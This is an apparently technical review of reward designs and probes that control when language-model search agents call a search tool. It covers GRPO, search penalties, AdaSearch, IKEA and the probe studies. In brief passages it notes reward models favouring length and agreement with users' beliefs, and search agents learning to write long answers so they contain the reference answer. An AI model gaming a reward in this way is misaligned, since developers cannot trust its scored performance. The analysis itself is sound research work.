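Xu and colleagues propose ranking answers by both correctness and tool use. A correct answer without a tool comes first, followed by a correct answer with one, a wrong answer without one, and a wrong answer with one. This penalizes the needless search for the capital of France, but like SlimSearcher's formula, it puts a lucky guess at the top. Ranking by the model's average accuracy over several attempts would reduce the risk of rewarding lucky guesses.

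### Length and other biases

Reward models can also favor searched answers for superficial reasons. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the responses people prefer in training data tend to be longer, so reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Searched answers may well be longer, because the model has more material to report.

Suppose there are equal numbers of searched and direct answers, both types are equally good, their scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and half of each pass the filter. If the reward model adds 0.5 to searched answers for their length and the cutoff stays the same, 69% of them pass, and they make up 58% of the filtered data.

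Removing the effect of length can make a reward model less accurate, since some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which two corrections for length lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people preferred the longer response. It also argues that correcting one bias can shift optimization pressure to others. For example, a reward model corrected for length might still score searched answers higher because of their citations.

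Developers can check for several of these biases by measuring the examples before and after filtering. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, and measures how much of a response repeats words from the question. *BiasReducer* (2026) also tests for assertiveness, flattery and appeals to authority, the last of which is probably closest to a preference for citations.

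*Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier findings that preference models can favor responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. This bias could matter for questions with false premises. A model with it might have preferred Hailuo AI's false account of NaVi's victory to the search-based answer that corrected the user. MiniMax's separate truthfulness score should help prevent this.

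These studies concern general chat and mathematics, so they do not show how strongly reward models favor searched answers. Developers could test this by adapting a method from *One Bias After Another* (2026), which has a model lengthen correct solutions to school mathematics problems, to 477 words on average, without changing the answers. Because the answers stay correct, any change in score must come from the rewriting. For search, developers could add citations to a correct direct answer, leave its claims unchanged, and see whether the score rises.

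## How do reinforcement-learning rewards shift the search decision?

Filtering and fine-tuning use examples chosen in advance to shape the search decision, while reinforcement learning has the model try both searching and answering from memory. Most of the studies below train Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and they mainly vary the reward.

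### How a group of attempts becomes an update

Many of these studies use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model produces a group of rollouts, each rollout gets a reward *r*, and GRPO calculates its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens the model wrote in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference version. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline.

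Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In a group of eight rollouts, five search and four of them are right, while three answer from memory and one is right. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right rollout an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The average advantage is 0.36 for the rollouts that search and −0.60 for those that answer from memory, so the model becomes more likely to search. If all eight rollouts had been right, every advantage would have been zero and training on the question would not have changed the model.

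### Why rewarding only right answers leads to constant searching

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for an exact-match answer and 0 otherwise. The prompt allowed the model to search if it found that it lacked some knowledge, and searches per question rose during training. In *SAAS*, when the model was rewarded only for its answers, the share of rollouts without a search fell to nearly zero by step 50. By the end of training, about half of the searches came after the model already had enough evidence.

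The zero advantages help explain this. GRPO pushes the model toward searching on questions where searching helps. On questions the model can answer either way, most groups contain only correct answers, so their advantages are zero and GRPO doesn't discourage searching. The model then carries its search habit over to these questions. *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a related explanation, which is that searching earns the reward more often than relying on memory early in training, so the updates suppress the use of memory.

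The reward produced more accurate models. Across seven question sets, Jin and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter model, trained with PPO, answered 43.1% correctly, compared with 30.4% for one fixed retrieval per question and 27.6% for a model trained the same way without search. GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward could collapse in long runs. GRPO scored about one point higher than PPO on three of the four models tested and eight points lower on the fourth.

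More searching can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Chen and colleagues followed questions that a Qwen3-4B model had answered correctly at training step 20 with zero, one or two searches. By step 240, the model was searching more in all three groups, and noisy search results had made some of its answers wrong.

### What a fixed price per search does

The obvious way to discourage unnecessary searches is to reduce the reward for each search. Lin and colleagues tested a reward of 1 − 0.05*n* for a right answer after *n* searches and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time from memory and 93% of the time after one search. Its average reward is 0.90 from memory and 0.93 × 0.95, or about 0.88, with the search. The model therefore learns to skip the search, even though searching would make its answers more accurate.

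Whether that is a mistake depends on how large the penalty should be. Under this reward, one search raises the expected reward only if *s* − *p* > 0.05*s*, so the penalty replaces *c* in the rule for when to search. If a search really warrants a penalty of 5% of a right answer's value, the model is correct to skip it. If it warrants only 1%, the model gives up too much accuracy for what it saves by not searching.

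GRPO can also greatly strengthen the search penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time from memory and every time after one search. With a penalty of 0.05, searching gets a reward of 0.95 and answering directly gets 0.80 on average. If four rollouts in a group of eight search and four don't, there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all eight are right and their rewards differ only by the penalty. The standard deviation is then 0.025, so each searching rollout gets an advantage of −1 and each direct one gets +1. A penalty of 0.001 would produce the same advantages. Averaged over all possible outcomes for such a group, a searching rollout has an advantage of −0.18, so training discourages searching even though it raises accuracy by 20 percentage points.

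That calculation ignores GRPO's other terms, but the experimental results are consistent with it. Lin and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 33.2% of questions correctly with the penalty and 38.1% without it. In *SAAS*, a fixed penalty gave lower accuracy than no penalty, and training collapsed around step 250 as searches fell sharply.

Rewarding a model for searching less mainly lowers accuracy on questions that need several searches. Chen and colleagues tested OTC-PO on Qwen3-4B. This method gives correct answers a higher reward when they use fewer tool calls. On multi-step questions, it cut searches from 3.16 to 2.06 per question, and accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.3%. On single-fact questions, it cut searches from 1.41 to 1.02, and accuracy barely changed.

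### Rewards with more conditions

Huang and colleagues' method, IKEA, makes the price of a search depend on whether the answer is right. A badly formatted rollout earns −1. The others earn:

- 1 + *r*₊(1 − *n*/*N*) for a right answer after *n* searches, where *N* is the maximum number allowed
- *r*₋ for a wrong answer after at least one search
- 0 for a wrong answer without a search

The bonus *r*₊ favors answering from memory when memory is right, and the much smaller *r*₋ favors searching when the answer would be wrong either way. With invented values of *r*₊ = 0.3, *r*₋ = 0.05 and *N* = 3, a right answer earns 1.3 from memory and 1.2 after one search, while a wrong answer earns 0 from memory and 0.05 after a search.

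The consolation reward does not depend on whether the search found anything. For the question of who will be president in 2075, which no page answers, *p* = 0.10 and *s* = 0.12, so the average reward is 0.13 for answering directly and 0.19 for searching. IKEA would therefore train a model to search on this question.

Huang and colleagues balanced the training questions as well as the reward, using equal numbers that the model could and could not answer from memory. They then removed parts of the method from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

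| Version | Right answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.4% | 1.07 |
| No consolation payment | 43.2% | 0.89 |
| No bonus or consolation payment | 48.6% | 1.86 |
| Trained only on questions it knew | 43.3% | 0.49 |
| Trained only on questions it did not know | 41.9% | 1.44 |

Two of these averages are probably too low. The version without the consolation reward scored 0.21% on one of its eight test sets, where the full method scored 20.7%, and the version trained only on unknown questions has a similar entry of 0.35%. Both entries look like fractions printed as percentages. If they should be 21% and 35%, the averages rise to 45.8% and 46.2%, and the full method's lead over both versions shrinks from five or six points to two or three. The search counts are unaffected, and they show that the choice of training questions changed the search rate about as much as the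 reward did.

*R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a bonus to the rollouts that answer a question correctly with the fewest searches. The bonus is 2σ², up to a cap, where σ is the standard deviation of the search counts across rollouts on that question. A correct answer also earns 1 if it is no longer than ten words, a limit added because models learned to write long answers that were more likely to contain the reference answer. A format error subtracts 2 from the reward.

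This design gives some protection against rewarding lucky guesses. If one of sixteen rollouts guesses correctly from memory and the other fifteen are right after one search each, the guess gets a bonus of only 0.12. If eight answer correctly from memory and eight answer correctly after searching, each direct answer gets 0.50. The protection fails when the other rollouts use many searches. If the other fifteen used four each, the lone guess would get 1.9 before the cap.

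Song and colleagues also try to expand what the model can answer from memory. A second model rewrites successful searches as reasoning that reaches the answer without searching, and the main model trains on these texts during reinforcement learning. On two sets of multi-step questions from outside the training data, removing this step lowered accuracy by 2.0 and 3.4 points. Removing the bonus for fewer searches lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 0.4 points and added 0.2 to 0.3 searches per question. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the model searched about once per question and scored 13 points lower on both sets.

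β-GRPO, which Wu and colleagues introduced in *Search Wisely*, sets no price on searching. A right answer earns 1 only if the model gave every token in its search queries a probability above a threshold β, which they set at 0.4. A right answer without any search also earns 1. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because rollouts with more confident queries tended to be more accurate.

Training started from a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model, because a model trained from scratch with this reward failed to learn how to search. Further training raised accuracy to 34.4%, compared with 30.9% for the same training with the ordinary reward. The error rate in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, but the share of unnecessary searches fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%. The second drop is unsurprisingly small, since a model can be very sure how to word a search it doesn't need, such as one for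 the capital of France. The rule also puts searches with several queries at a disadvantage, because if each query has an 80% chance of clearing the threshold, three in a row all clear it only 51% of the time.

### Scoring the decision itself

Lin and colleagues' search-decision F1 compares each decision with a label based on whether the model can answer from memory. Its positive class is "search not needed", so a true positive (TP) is a direct answer to a question the model knows. A false positive (FP) is a direct answer to one it doesn't know, which is under-search. A false negative (FN) is a search on a question it knows, which is over-search. The score is

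F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

multiplied by 100. It combines precision, the share of direct answers that went to known questions, with recall, the share of known questions that the model answered directly. A model that always searches scores 0, even if most of its searches were necessary.

The F1 scores that Lin and colleagues report for models that never search do not fit this formula. One such model has 27.6% true positives, 72.4% false positives and no false negatives, so its F1 should be 55.2/127.6, or 43.3%. The paper gives 27.6%, the same as the model's accuracy, and every other model in the paper that never searches has the same discrepancy. If such a model answers a share *p* of the questions correctly, its F1 should be 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is higher than *p* unless *p* is 0 or 1. The table below uses the corrected figure, calculated for each of the seven test sets and then averaged.

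### AdaSearch: learning to answer, then learning to decide

Lin and colleagues' method, AdaSearch, keeps the search decision out of the reward for answering. In the first stage, the model practices each question under two prompts, one that requires an answer from memory and one that provides the search tool, and is rewarded only for correct answers. Rollouts from the two prompts form separate GRPO groups, so a searching rollout is compared only with other searching rollouts. The model can therefore improve at both tasks without one displacing the other.

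Before the second stage, Lin and colleagues label each question by the model's closed-book solve rate. They then use a third prompt to have the model reason about whether its own knowledge is enough and finish with yes or no. They again train it with GRPO, but the reward now depends only on this decision. It is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

In use, the model first gives its verdict. If the verdict is yes, it gets the memory prompt; otherwise it gets the search prompt, which allows up to three searches. The software discards the reasoning behind the verdict before the model starts answering. Users can read why the model chose to search, but the model has to generate an extra round of text for every question.

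The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The "Decision bonus" reward adds 0.5 to a rollout whose choice matches a label made before training.

| Method | Right answers (EM) | Search-decision F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 23.1 | 36.2 (printed as 23.1) | – | 100 |
| Search-R1 | 38.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.0 |
| Simple penalty | 33.2 | 47.3 | 36.1 | 76.8 |
| Decision bonus | 34.1 | 51.3 | 42.0 | 70.3 |
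| IKEA | 35.3 | 47.7 | 45.0 | 53.4 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 54.0 | 45.1 | 68.8 |
| AdaSearch with SFT | 37.0 | 51.1 | 45.9 | 59.5 |

AdaSearch has the best F1. The correction for models that never search cuts its lead over them from 31 points to 18 but leaves it first. Its precision is still low, since more than half of the questions it chose to answer from memory were ones it could not answer. Search-R1 is also 2.1 points more accurate. AdaSearch made 34–38% fewer searches, or roughly 0.6 fewer per question, so it is the better choice only if avoiding one search is worth more than about 3.5% of the value of a right answer.

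The SFT variant replaces the second stage with supervised fine-tuning on yes-or-no answers without reasoning. On Qwen, it searched more often on questions it knew, which lowered its F1 and raised its accuracy by a point. On a Llama model of the same size, it scored below AdaSearch on both accuracy (36.6% against 39.0%) and F1 (55.6 against 60.6). Lin and colleagues attribute AdaSearch's advantage to the reasoning before its yes-or-no answer, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of questions. But the variant also changed the training method, so the comparison cannot show which change caused the difference.

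### Updating the boundary during training

AdaSearch labels each question once, between its two stages, while *SAAS* and AKBE (Chen and colleagues) keep relabeling questions during training.

*SAAS* penalizes searches according to the question's current label. If the model can answer from memory, every search reduces the reward by α. If it needs to search, the same penalty applies only to searches beyond *N*min, the fewest searches used by any rollout in the group that answered correctly. If the label is undetermined, there is no penalty. For example, a rollout that used three searches would lose α if *N*min was two, but 3α if the model could have answered from memory. The penalties apply only to fully correct answers, so searching less never raises the reward for a wrong one.

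The timing of the penalty also mattered. *SAAS* first rewards only answer quality and adds the search penalty once accuracy stops improving. Searches then drop from about 2.0 per question to below 1.0, while answer quality dips slightly and stabilizes. When the penalty applied from the start, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 40.9% accuracy instead of 45.8%, possibly because it learned to avoid searching before it learned to search well.

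AKBE leaves the reward alone and adds a second training signal, in which the model imitates one of its own successful rollouts:

| Right answers found | Rollout to imitate |
|---|---|
| Only with search | The right one with the fewest searches |
| With and without search | A right one without search |
| Only without search | A right one without search |
| Neither way | None |

This amounts to supervised fine-tuning inside reinforcement learning, on examples the model has just produced. Chen and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.05, and accuracy fell sharply at weights above 0.2.

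On multi-step questions, AKBE raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 45.4% to 46.8% and cut searches from 3.16 to 2.60. Training without the examples that include searches cut searches further, to 2.15, but accuracy dropped to 43.6%. As with the fine-tuning datasets discussed earlier, examples of not searching did harm when they weren't balanced by examples of searching. The extra rollouts add little training time because those without search are quick and the others become shorter over time. Training steps were 15% faster on average than under GRPO alone.

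Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 1.85 points over seven test sets. A good deal of that comes from a 4.8-point gain on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, so the gain there amounts to six more right answers. The average gain over the other six sets is 1.4 points.

### Judging each search

*AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) rewards each search separately by having the model attempt an answer after every search during training. The smallest sufficient depth, *d*, is the number of searches after which the attempt is first right. Each search up to that depth receives 0.4/*d* − 0.05, for a total of 0.4 − 0.05*d*, and each later search receives −0.1. If no attempt is right, every search receives 0.025. Further terms reward a right final answer, a correct format and any search that brings the attempted answer closer to the reference answer.

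The number of searches needed depends on the question and the model. When Sun and colleagues made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model search a fixed number of times, one search was nearly enough for ordinary factual questions. On Bamboogle, the model's accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell, while a 7-billion-parameter model peaked at two. A 3-billion-parameter model trained without the efficiency term made 3.28 searches per question and reached 43.3% accuracy, compared with 1.36 searches and 44.3% accuracy under the full method.

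AutoSearch trains a model to decide when to stop searching but does little to teach it when to start. The model doesn't attempt an answer before its first search, so the method can't identify questions that needed no search. Under its formulas, a right answer after one search also earns at least 0.35 more reward than a right answer from memory.

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, compare each action with what the model appears to believe. At every step they ask it separately whether it can answer confidently, and subtract the probability of "No" from the probability of "Yes". An action is consistent if the model answers when this score is positive or searches when it is negative. The reward is

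*R* = *C* × (1 + 0.1*k*),

where *C* is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *k* is the share of consistent steps. A right answer thus earns between 1 and 1.1. The model also has to assess a suggested action, chosen at random between searching and answering, before it picks its own.

The method's consistency reward and assessment step have different effects on searching. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the consistency reward raised searches from 1.60 to 2.14 per question and left accuracy almost unchanged (41.7% before, 41.9% after). Removing the assessment step instead lowered both, to 1.38 searches and 40.4%. When Qi and colleagues also rewarded consistency in wrong answers, the model searched only 1.12 times per question and accuracy fell to 39.6%.

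Like entropy, the consistency score can't detect confident mistakes. A model that is confidently wrong counts as consistent if it answers without searching. It gets no reward for that question, but nothing in the reward specifically encourages it to search there. Training could also raise *k* by changing the model's stated belief to match its action.

### Fewer searches, or better-chosen ones?

The table compares each method with Search-R1 on Qwen2.5-7B, using figures from that method's own paper. The two models in each row share a base model and a test.

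| Method | Test | Search-R1: right answers, searches | Method: right answers, searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKEA | Half known, half unknown questions | 45.0%, 1.85 | 50.1%, 0.91 |
| R1-Searcher++ | Multi-step questions, graded by a language model | 48.6%, 3.42 | 55.2%, 1.61 |
| SAAS | Seven sets, graded by a language model | 42.9%, 1.25 | 48.7%, 0.97 |
| AKBE | Multi-step questions | 43.2%, 3.77 | 45.2%, 2.94 |
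| AutoSearch | Six sets | 46.8%, 2.36 | 48.0%, 1.27 |
| MetaRAG | Seven sets | 39.6%, 2.61 | 45.4%, 1.74 |

The rows cannot be ranked against one another because they use different tests, search limits and grading. These differences make even Search-R1's count vary from 1.25 to 3.77 searches per question.

Every method in the table is more accurate than Search-R1 and searches less, yet in Lin and colleagues' tests every adaptive method was less accurate than Search-R1. The quality of the Search-R1 baseline may explain part of this difference. Lin and colleagues retrained Search-R1 with GRPO on the same balanced set of questions they used for AdaSearch, while Qi and colleagues took their Search-R1 figures from another paper. Qi and colleagues did run GiGPO, a method for crediting individual steps, themselves. MetaRAG beat it by 1.5 points on the 7-billion-parameter model but needed about 0.5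 more searches per question. Those extra searches are worthwhile only if the penalty for one search is less than 3% of the value of a right answer.

IKEA's 3-billion-parameter version beat Search-R1 by 6.3 points on questions the model could answer from memory and trailed by 1.3 points on the others, so its overall advantage would be smaller on a test with fewer questions of the first kind.

Many of the savings also came from stopping sooner, not from skipping the first search. IKEA's 3-billion-parameter model averaged 1.00 to 1.15 searches on known questions and 1.02 to 1.21 on unknown ones, depending on the set, so it seems to have learned to search about once whether or not it knew the answer. The larger instruction-tuned version searched less on known questions, averaging 0.56 to 0.93 searches, than on unknown ones, where it averaged 0.89 to 1.38. On questions about a single fact, the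 7-billion-parameter AKBE model averaged 1.00 searches and AutoSearch 1.04 to 1.09.

The 7-billion-parameter *SAAS* model came closest to matching its searches to what it could answer from memory. Without search, its base model answered 55.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, 28.2% of Natural Questions and 16.9% of PopQA. After training, SAAS averaged 0.56, 0.74 and 1.01 searches per question on these sets, searching less where the base model had been more accurate. Across all seven sets, it still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered from memory, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1.

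## How does the search decision become a token, and does it match what the model knows?

The training methods described so far all change how likely a model is to generate the token that calls a tool. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and change how the surrounding software responds to that likelihood. Several 2026 studies examine models' internal activations to see whether the decision to call a tool matches what the model can do without one.

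### One search, from tag to results

In Jin and colleagues' Search-R1, the model writes its searches and answers between pairs of tags. Asked about the metal price, it might write the query "precious metal price New Delhi 18 November 2025" between search tags. The software stops the model at the closing tag, sends the query to the search engine and appends the top three passages between information tags. The model then continues writing with the passages in its context.

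If the model writes a closing answer tag instead, the attempt ends. If it stops without either tag, the software appends a short statement that the action was incorrect and lets the model try again. Every round counts toward a fixed limit, so a malformed search uses as much of the limit as a valid one.

The software has to stop the model at the closing tag because the model might otherwise continue and invent plausible search results.

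A tag can be ordinary text that the model spells out in several tokens, or a reserved token, which is a single vocabulary entry with no other use. Qwen3 models have a reserved token that opens a tool call, and MiniMax's model also starts its searches with special tokens. With a reserved token, the software can read the decision from a single probability. With ordinary tags, the first token may not reveal the decision, since a search tag and an answer tag both begin with an angle bracket. If the model gives the bracket a probability of 0.9 and then gives "search" 0.5, the probability of a search is 0.45. But a prompt alone can introduce ordinary tags, while the model must be trained to use a newly added token.

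Adapt-LLM (Labruna, Campos and Azkune, 2024) is an early example of training a model to produce such a token. The model first answered each training question once without any documents, and this single attempt determined whether it was labeled as knowing the answer. If it was right, the training example paired the question with the answer. If it was wrong, the example paired the question with a special retrieval token, and a second example showed how to answer with a relevant passage.

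### Deciding at once or after reasoning

A model can generate the token that starts a tool call immediately, or it can write out its reasoning first. Search-R1's prompt requires the model to reason before its first action and after each set of results. AdaSearch has the model reason about its own knowledge in a separate step.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 2,250 test tasks of 15 types. Only three types, with 450 of the tasks, involve looking something up: searching a set of documents, finding historical dates, and finding the rules of games. Of the other 12 types, five are arithmetic or similar calculation, five involve following a procedure, such as predicting what a piece of code will print, and two test knowledge of hashes and ciphers.

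When Qwen3-4B reasoned about whether it needed a tool, its tool calls fell from 2,118 to 1,024 and its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 83.4%. Two Llama models almost stopped calling tools. They wrote that they intended to make a call but never generated the tokens for a valid one, so the decision had no effect. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

On real search questions, reasoning first had the opposite effect. Sun and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a search tool and questions from six standard sets, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Reasoning first increased the number of searches on all six sets, by 4–40%, and changed accuracy by between −2.8 and +1.6 points. Asking a model to think about whether it needs to search therefore doesn't reliably make it search less.

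### Why retrieved text stays out of the loss

A finished rollout contains text from both the model and the search engine. Without a correction, reinforcement learning would make the model more likely to produce both kinds of text whenever the rollout succeeded. If the model wrote 100 tokens and the search engine supplied 400, 80% of the training signal would come from words the model did not choose, and would push it to write encyclopedia passages itself.

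Loss masking removes this effect. Jin and colleagues give each token the model wrote a weight of 1 and each retrieved token a weight of 0, then average the loss over only the tokens with weight 1. They apply the same mask to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The retrieved passages still influence training because the model reads them before writing its next words, but their tokens don't count toward the loss.

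The mask raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34.3% to 43.1%, with gains of 6 to 13 points on each of the seven question sets. Without it, Search-R1 would have lost more than two-thirds of its advantage over one fixed retrieval per question.

Supervised fine-tuning needs a similar mask. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of tool use, they excluded the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool's responses from the loss. Without the mask, the model would also learn to predict search results, which often contain facts it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such facts can make a model less accurate.

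### Changing the search rate with a threshold

Because the decision depends on a probability, software can adjust the search rate without retraining the model. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, define the probability of a call as

*P*(call) = *p*(tool token) / (*p*(tool token) + *p*(best other token)).

If the tool token has a probability of 0.24 and the most likely other token has 0.36, *P*(call) is 0.24/0.60, or 0.4. Greedy decoding picks the more likely token, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5, so the model answers directly. If a developer lowers the threshold to 0.2, the software inserts the tool token and the model searches.

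Self-RAG, a 2023 system, uses a model that generates special tokens to signal whether to retrieve and to grade the retrieved passages and the answer. The software retrieves when the probability of the "retrieve" token, relative to the alternatives, exceeds a threshold the developer chooses. The same trained model can therefore retrieve often for tasks where errors have serious consequences and rarely for casual writing.

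Changing the threshold changes how many questions lead to a search, but not how the questions rank by *P*(call). Suppose *P*(call) is 0.7 for the metal price, 0.4 for the Counter-Strike final and 0.1 for the Arms Trade Treaty. A threshold of 0.5 gives one search and a threshold of 0.2 gives two, and both are sensible choices. But if *P*(call) were 0.45 for the treaty, no threshold could make the model look up the final without also looking up the treaty.

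*P*(call) measures how inclined the model is to call a tool, which may differ from how much a call would help, so the threshold is also not the *c* in the rule *s* − *p* > *c*. As with Google's dynamic retrieval, a developer has to find a suitable threshold by testing sample requests. Adjusting the threshold is less useful when the model reasons first, because once it has written that it should look something up, the probability of a search is probably already close to 1.

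### Predicting tool need from hidden states

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The final hidden states determine the probability of each possible next token, including the tool token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers use probes to test whether they can read some fact from the hidden states, such as whether the model will need a tool.

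Sun and colleagues trained a probe for each of six models. They had the model attempt each task without tools, and labeled the task as needing a tool if the model failed. They then recorded the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained each probe on 900 tasks and used it to make predictions for the other 2,250.

The six probes had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needed a tool than to a randomly chosen task that did not, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

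Some of that comes from the mix of tasks. Sun and colleagues built easy, medium and hard versions of each type, and the models solved about 69%, 54% and 16% of them without tools. A score based only on difficulty level would have an AUROC of about 0.74. The probes do better than that, and they still reach 0.83 to 0.96 within a single level. But the task type also helps predict whether a model will succeed without tools. A model can answer an easy question about a capital city more reliably than it can produce a hash from memory, and the hard document searches concern invented names such as "Taskforce Nimbus-73". Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out such surface cues.

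The probe's prediction determines the first sentence of the model's response, which is written for the model and says either that it can manage without a tool or that it needs one. The model writes the rest and can still do the opposite. With the threshold at 0.5, the six models made 38% fewer tool calls on average and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. Telling the models that tools were expensive cut calls by a similar amount but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

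| Model | Probe AUROC | Change in tool calls | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | −21% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | −38% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | −45% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | −52% | −4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | −36% | −9.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | −34% | +5.2 |

The average combines very different results for the two Llama models, and without the larger one the average loss would be 3.1 points. The larger model scored 88–89% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it improved regardless of which sentence the probe chose. The smaller one had already lost about 10 points at a threshold of 0.1, where the probe recommended a tool most often. For both models, having any such sentence at the start seems to have mattered more than whether it was the right one.

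The Qwen results are better evidence for the probe. For Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues also chose the sentence using other scores, including the tool token's own probability. The table gives accuracy, with calls per task in brackets.

| Score used to choose the sentence | Mild reduction in calls | Larger reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90.4% (0.76) | 88.5% (0.58) |
| Model's answer when asked if it can solve the task | 87.1% (0.76) | 85.5% (0.62) |
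| Tool token's probability | 85.6% (0.76) | 82.9% (0.60) |

For the same number of calls, using the probe to decide when to search gave answers 4.8 points more accurate than using the tool token's probability. If a right answer scores 1 and each call subtracts 0.05, the probe's mild setting scores 0.87 per task, compared with 0.84 for the unmodified model and at most 0.82 for any cutoff tested on the tool token's probability. The hidden states therefore contain useful information that the first token's probability does not reflect.

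Fine-tuning did not teach the model to use this information. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 900 examples, which gave direct answers for tasks the model could solve and tool calls for the others. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but the number of calls stayed about the same. With 6,000 examples, the number of calls rose slightly. Training on examples matched to a model's abilities therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to base its decisions on those abilities.

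### Do the probes work for search?

Probes were less accurate on real search questions. Sun and colleagues trained new probes for Qwen3-4B on half of each of the six question sets and tested them on the other half. AUROC ranged from 0.64 on MuSiQue to 0.84 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.95 for the same model on the mixed tasks.

On HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts, the steering sentence nevertheless cut searches from 802 to 404 over 250 questions, and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. On Natural Questions, whose questions usually need one fact, searches fell only from 263 to 248, and accuracy fell from 44.8% to 42.0%. These figures use the best threshold for each set, chosen after seeing the test results.

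Telling the model in the prompt that using the tool was mandatory, a much simpler change, cut searches on HotpotQA just as far, to 367. Accuracy was 26.0%, the same as with the ordinary prompt. The ordinary prompt may have led to many redundant follow-up searches, which almost any firmer instruction would reduce. The probe's remaining advantage is 2.8 points, or seven questions.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, give another reason to be careful about what a probe detects. They studied which tool a model picks, rather than whether it calls one. They could predict the right tool from the model's hidden states, but a separate program that saw only the user's request predicted it about as well. A probe may therefore detect what a request is about, even if the model doesn't use that information to choose a tool.

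What a probe learns also depends on its labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) trains probes to warn when an agent is about to skip a tool it needs or call one it doesn't. The labels come from the correct next action in recorded agent runs, so the probes learn what the task calls for, which may differ from what the particular model can do alone.

### When need and action diverge

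Cheng and colleagues measured how often models' tool calls match their abilities. They gave four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems. Each model first tried every question ten times without tools. Cheng and colleagues labeled a tool as necessary for a question if the model failed even once.

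The models' actions disagreed with these labels on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions. The table gives the search results in more detail and includes a calculated figure for a model that never searched.

| Model | Searched when "necessary" | Searched when not | Mismatch | Mismatch if it never searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 18% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
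| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 34% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 21% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 17% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

All four models searched more often when the label called for it, though the difference was small for Qwen3-4B. But each would have matched the labels more often by never searching.

The labels are strict, which makes some reasonable decisions look wrong. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. One failure is enough to label the question as needing a search, although searching could raise the chance of a right answer by at most 5 percentage points. The labels also don't account for whether the search tool would find anything useful.

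Cheng and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict these labels and another to predict whether the model would call the tool. The first set predicted need more accurately for arithmetic than for factual questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a long calculation looks difficult, while the wording of a factual question gives little sign of whether the model knows the answer. The second set predicted tool calls well in both tasks.

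Cheng and colleagues then traced the errors and found that in most mismatches, the probe correctly predicted whether the model needed a tool, but the model did the opposite. They call this a gap between knowing and doing. That name fits only if the model knows whatever a probe can read. But they trained the probe to match the labels, and nobody trained the model's actions to do so, so the probe unsurprisingly matches them better. They also accept that their evidence about the need probe is only correlational.

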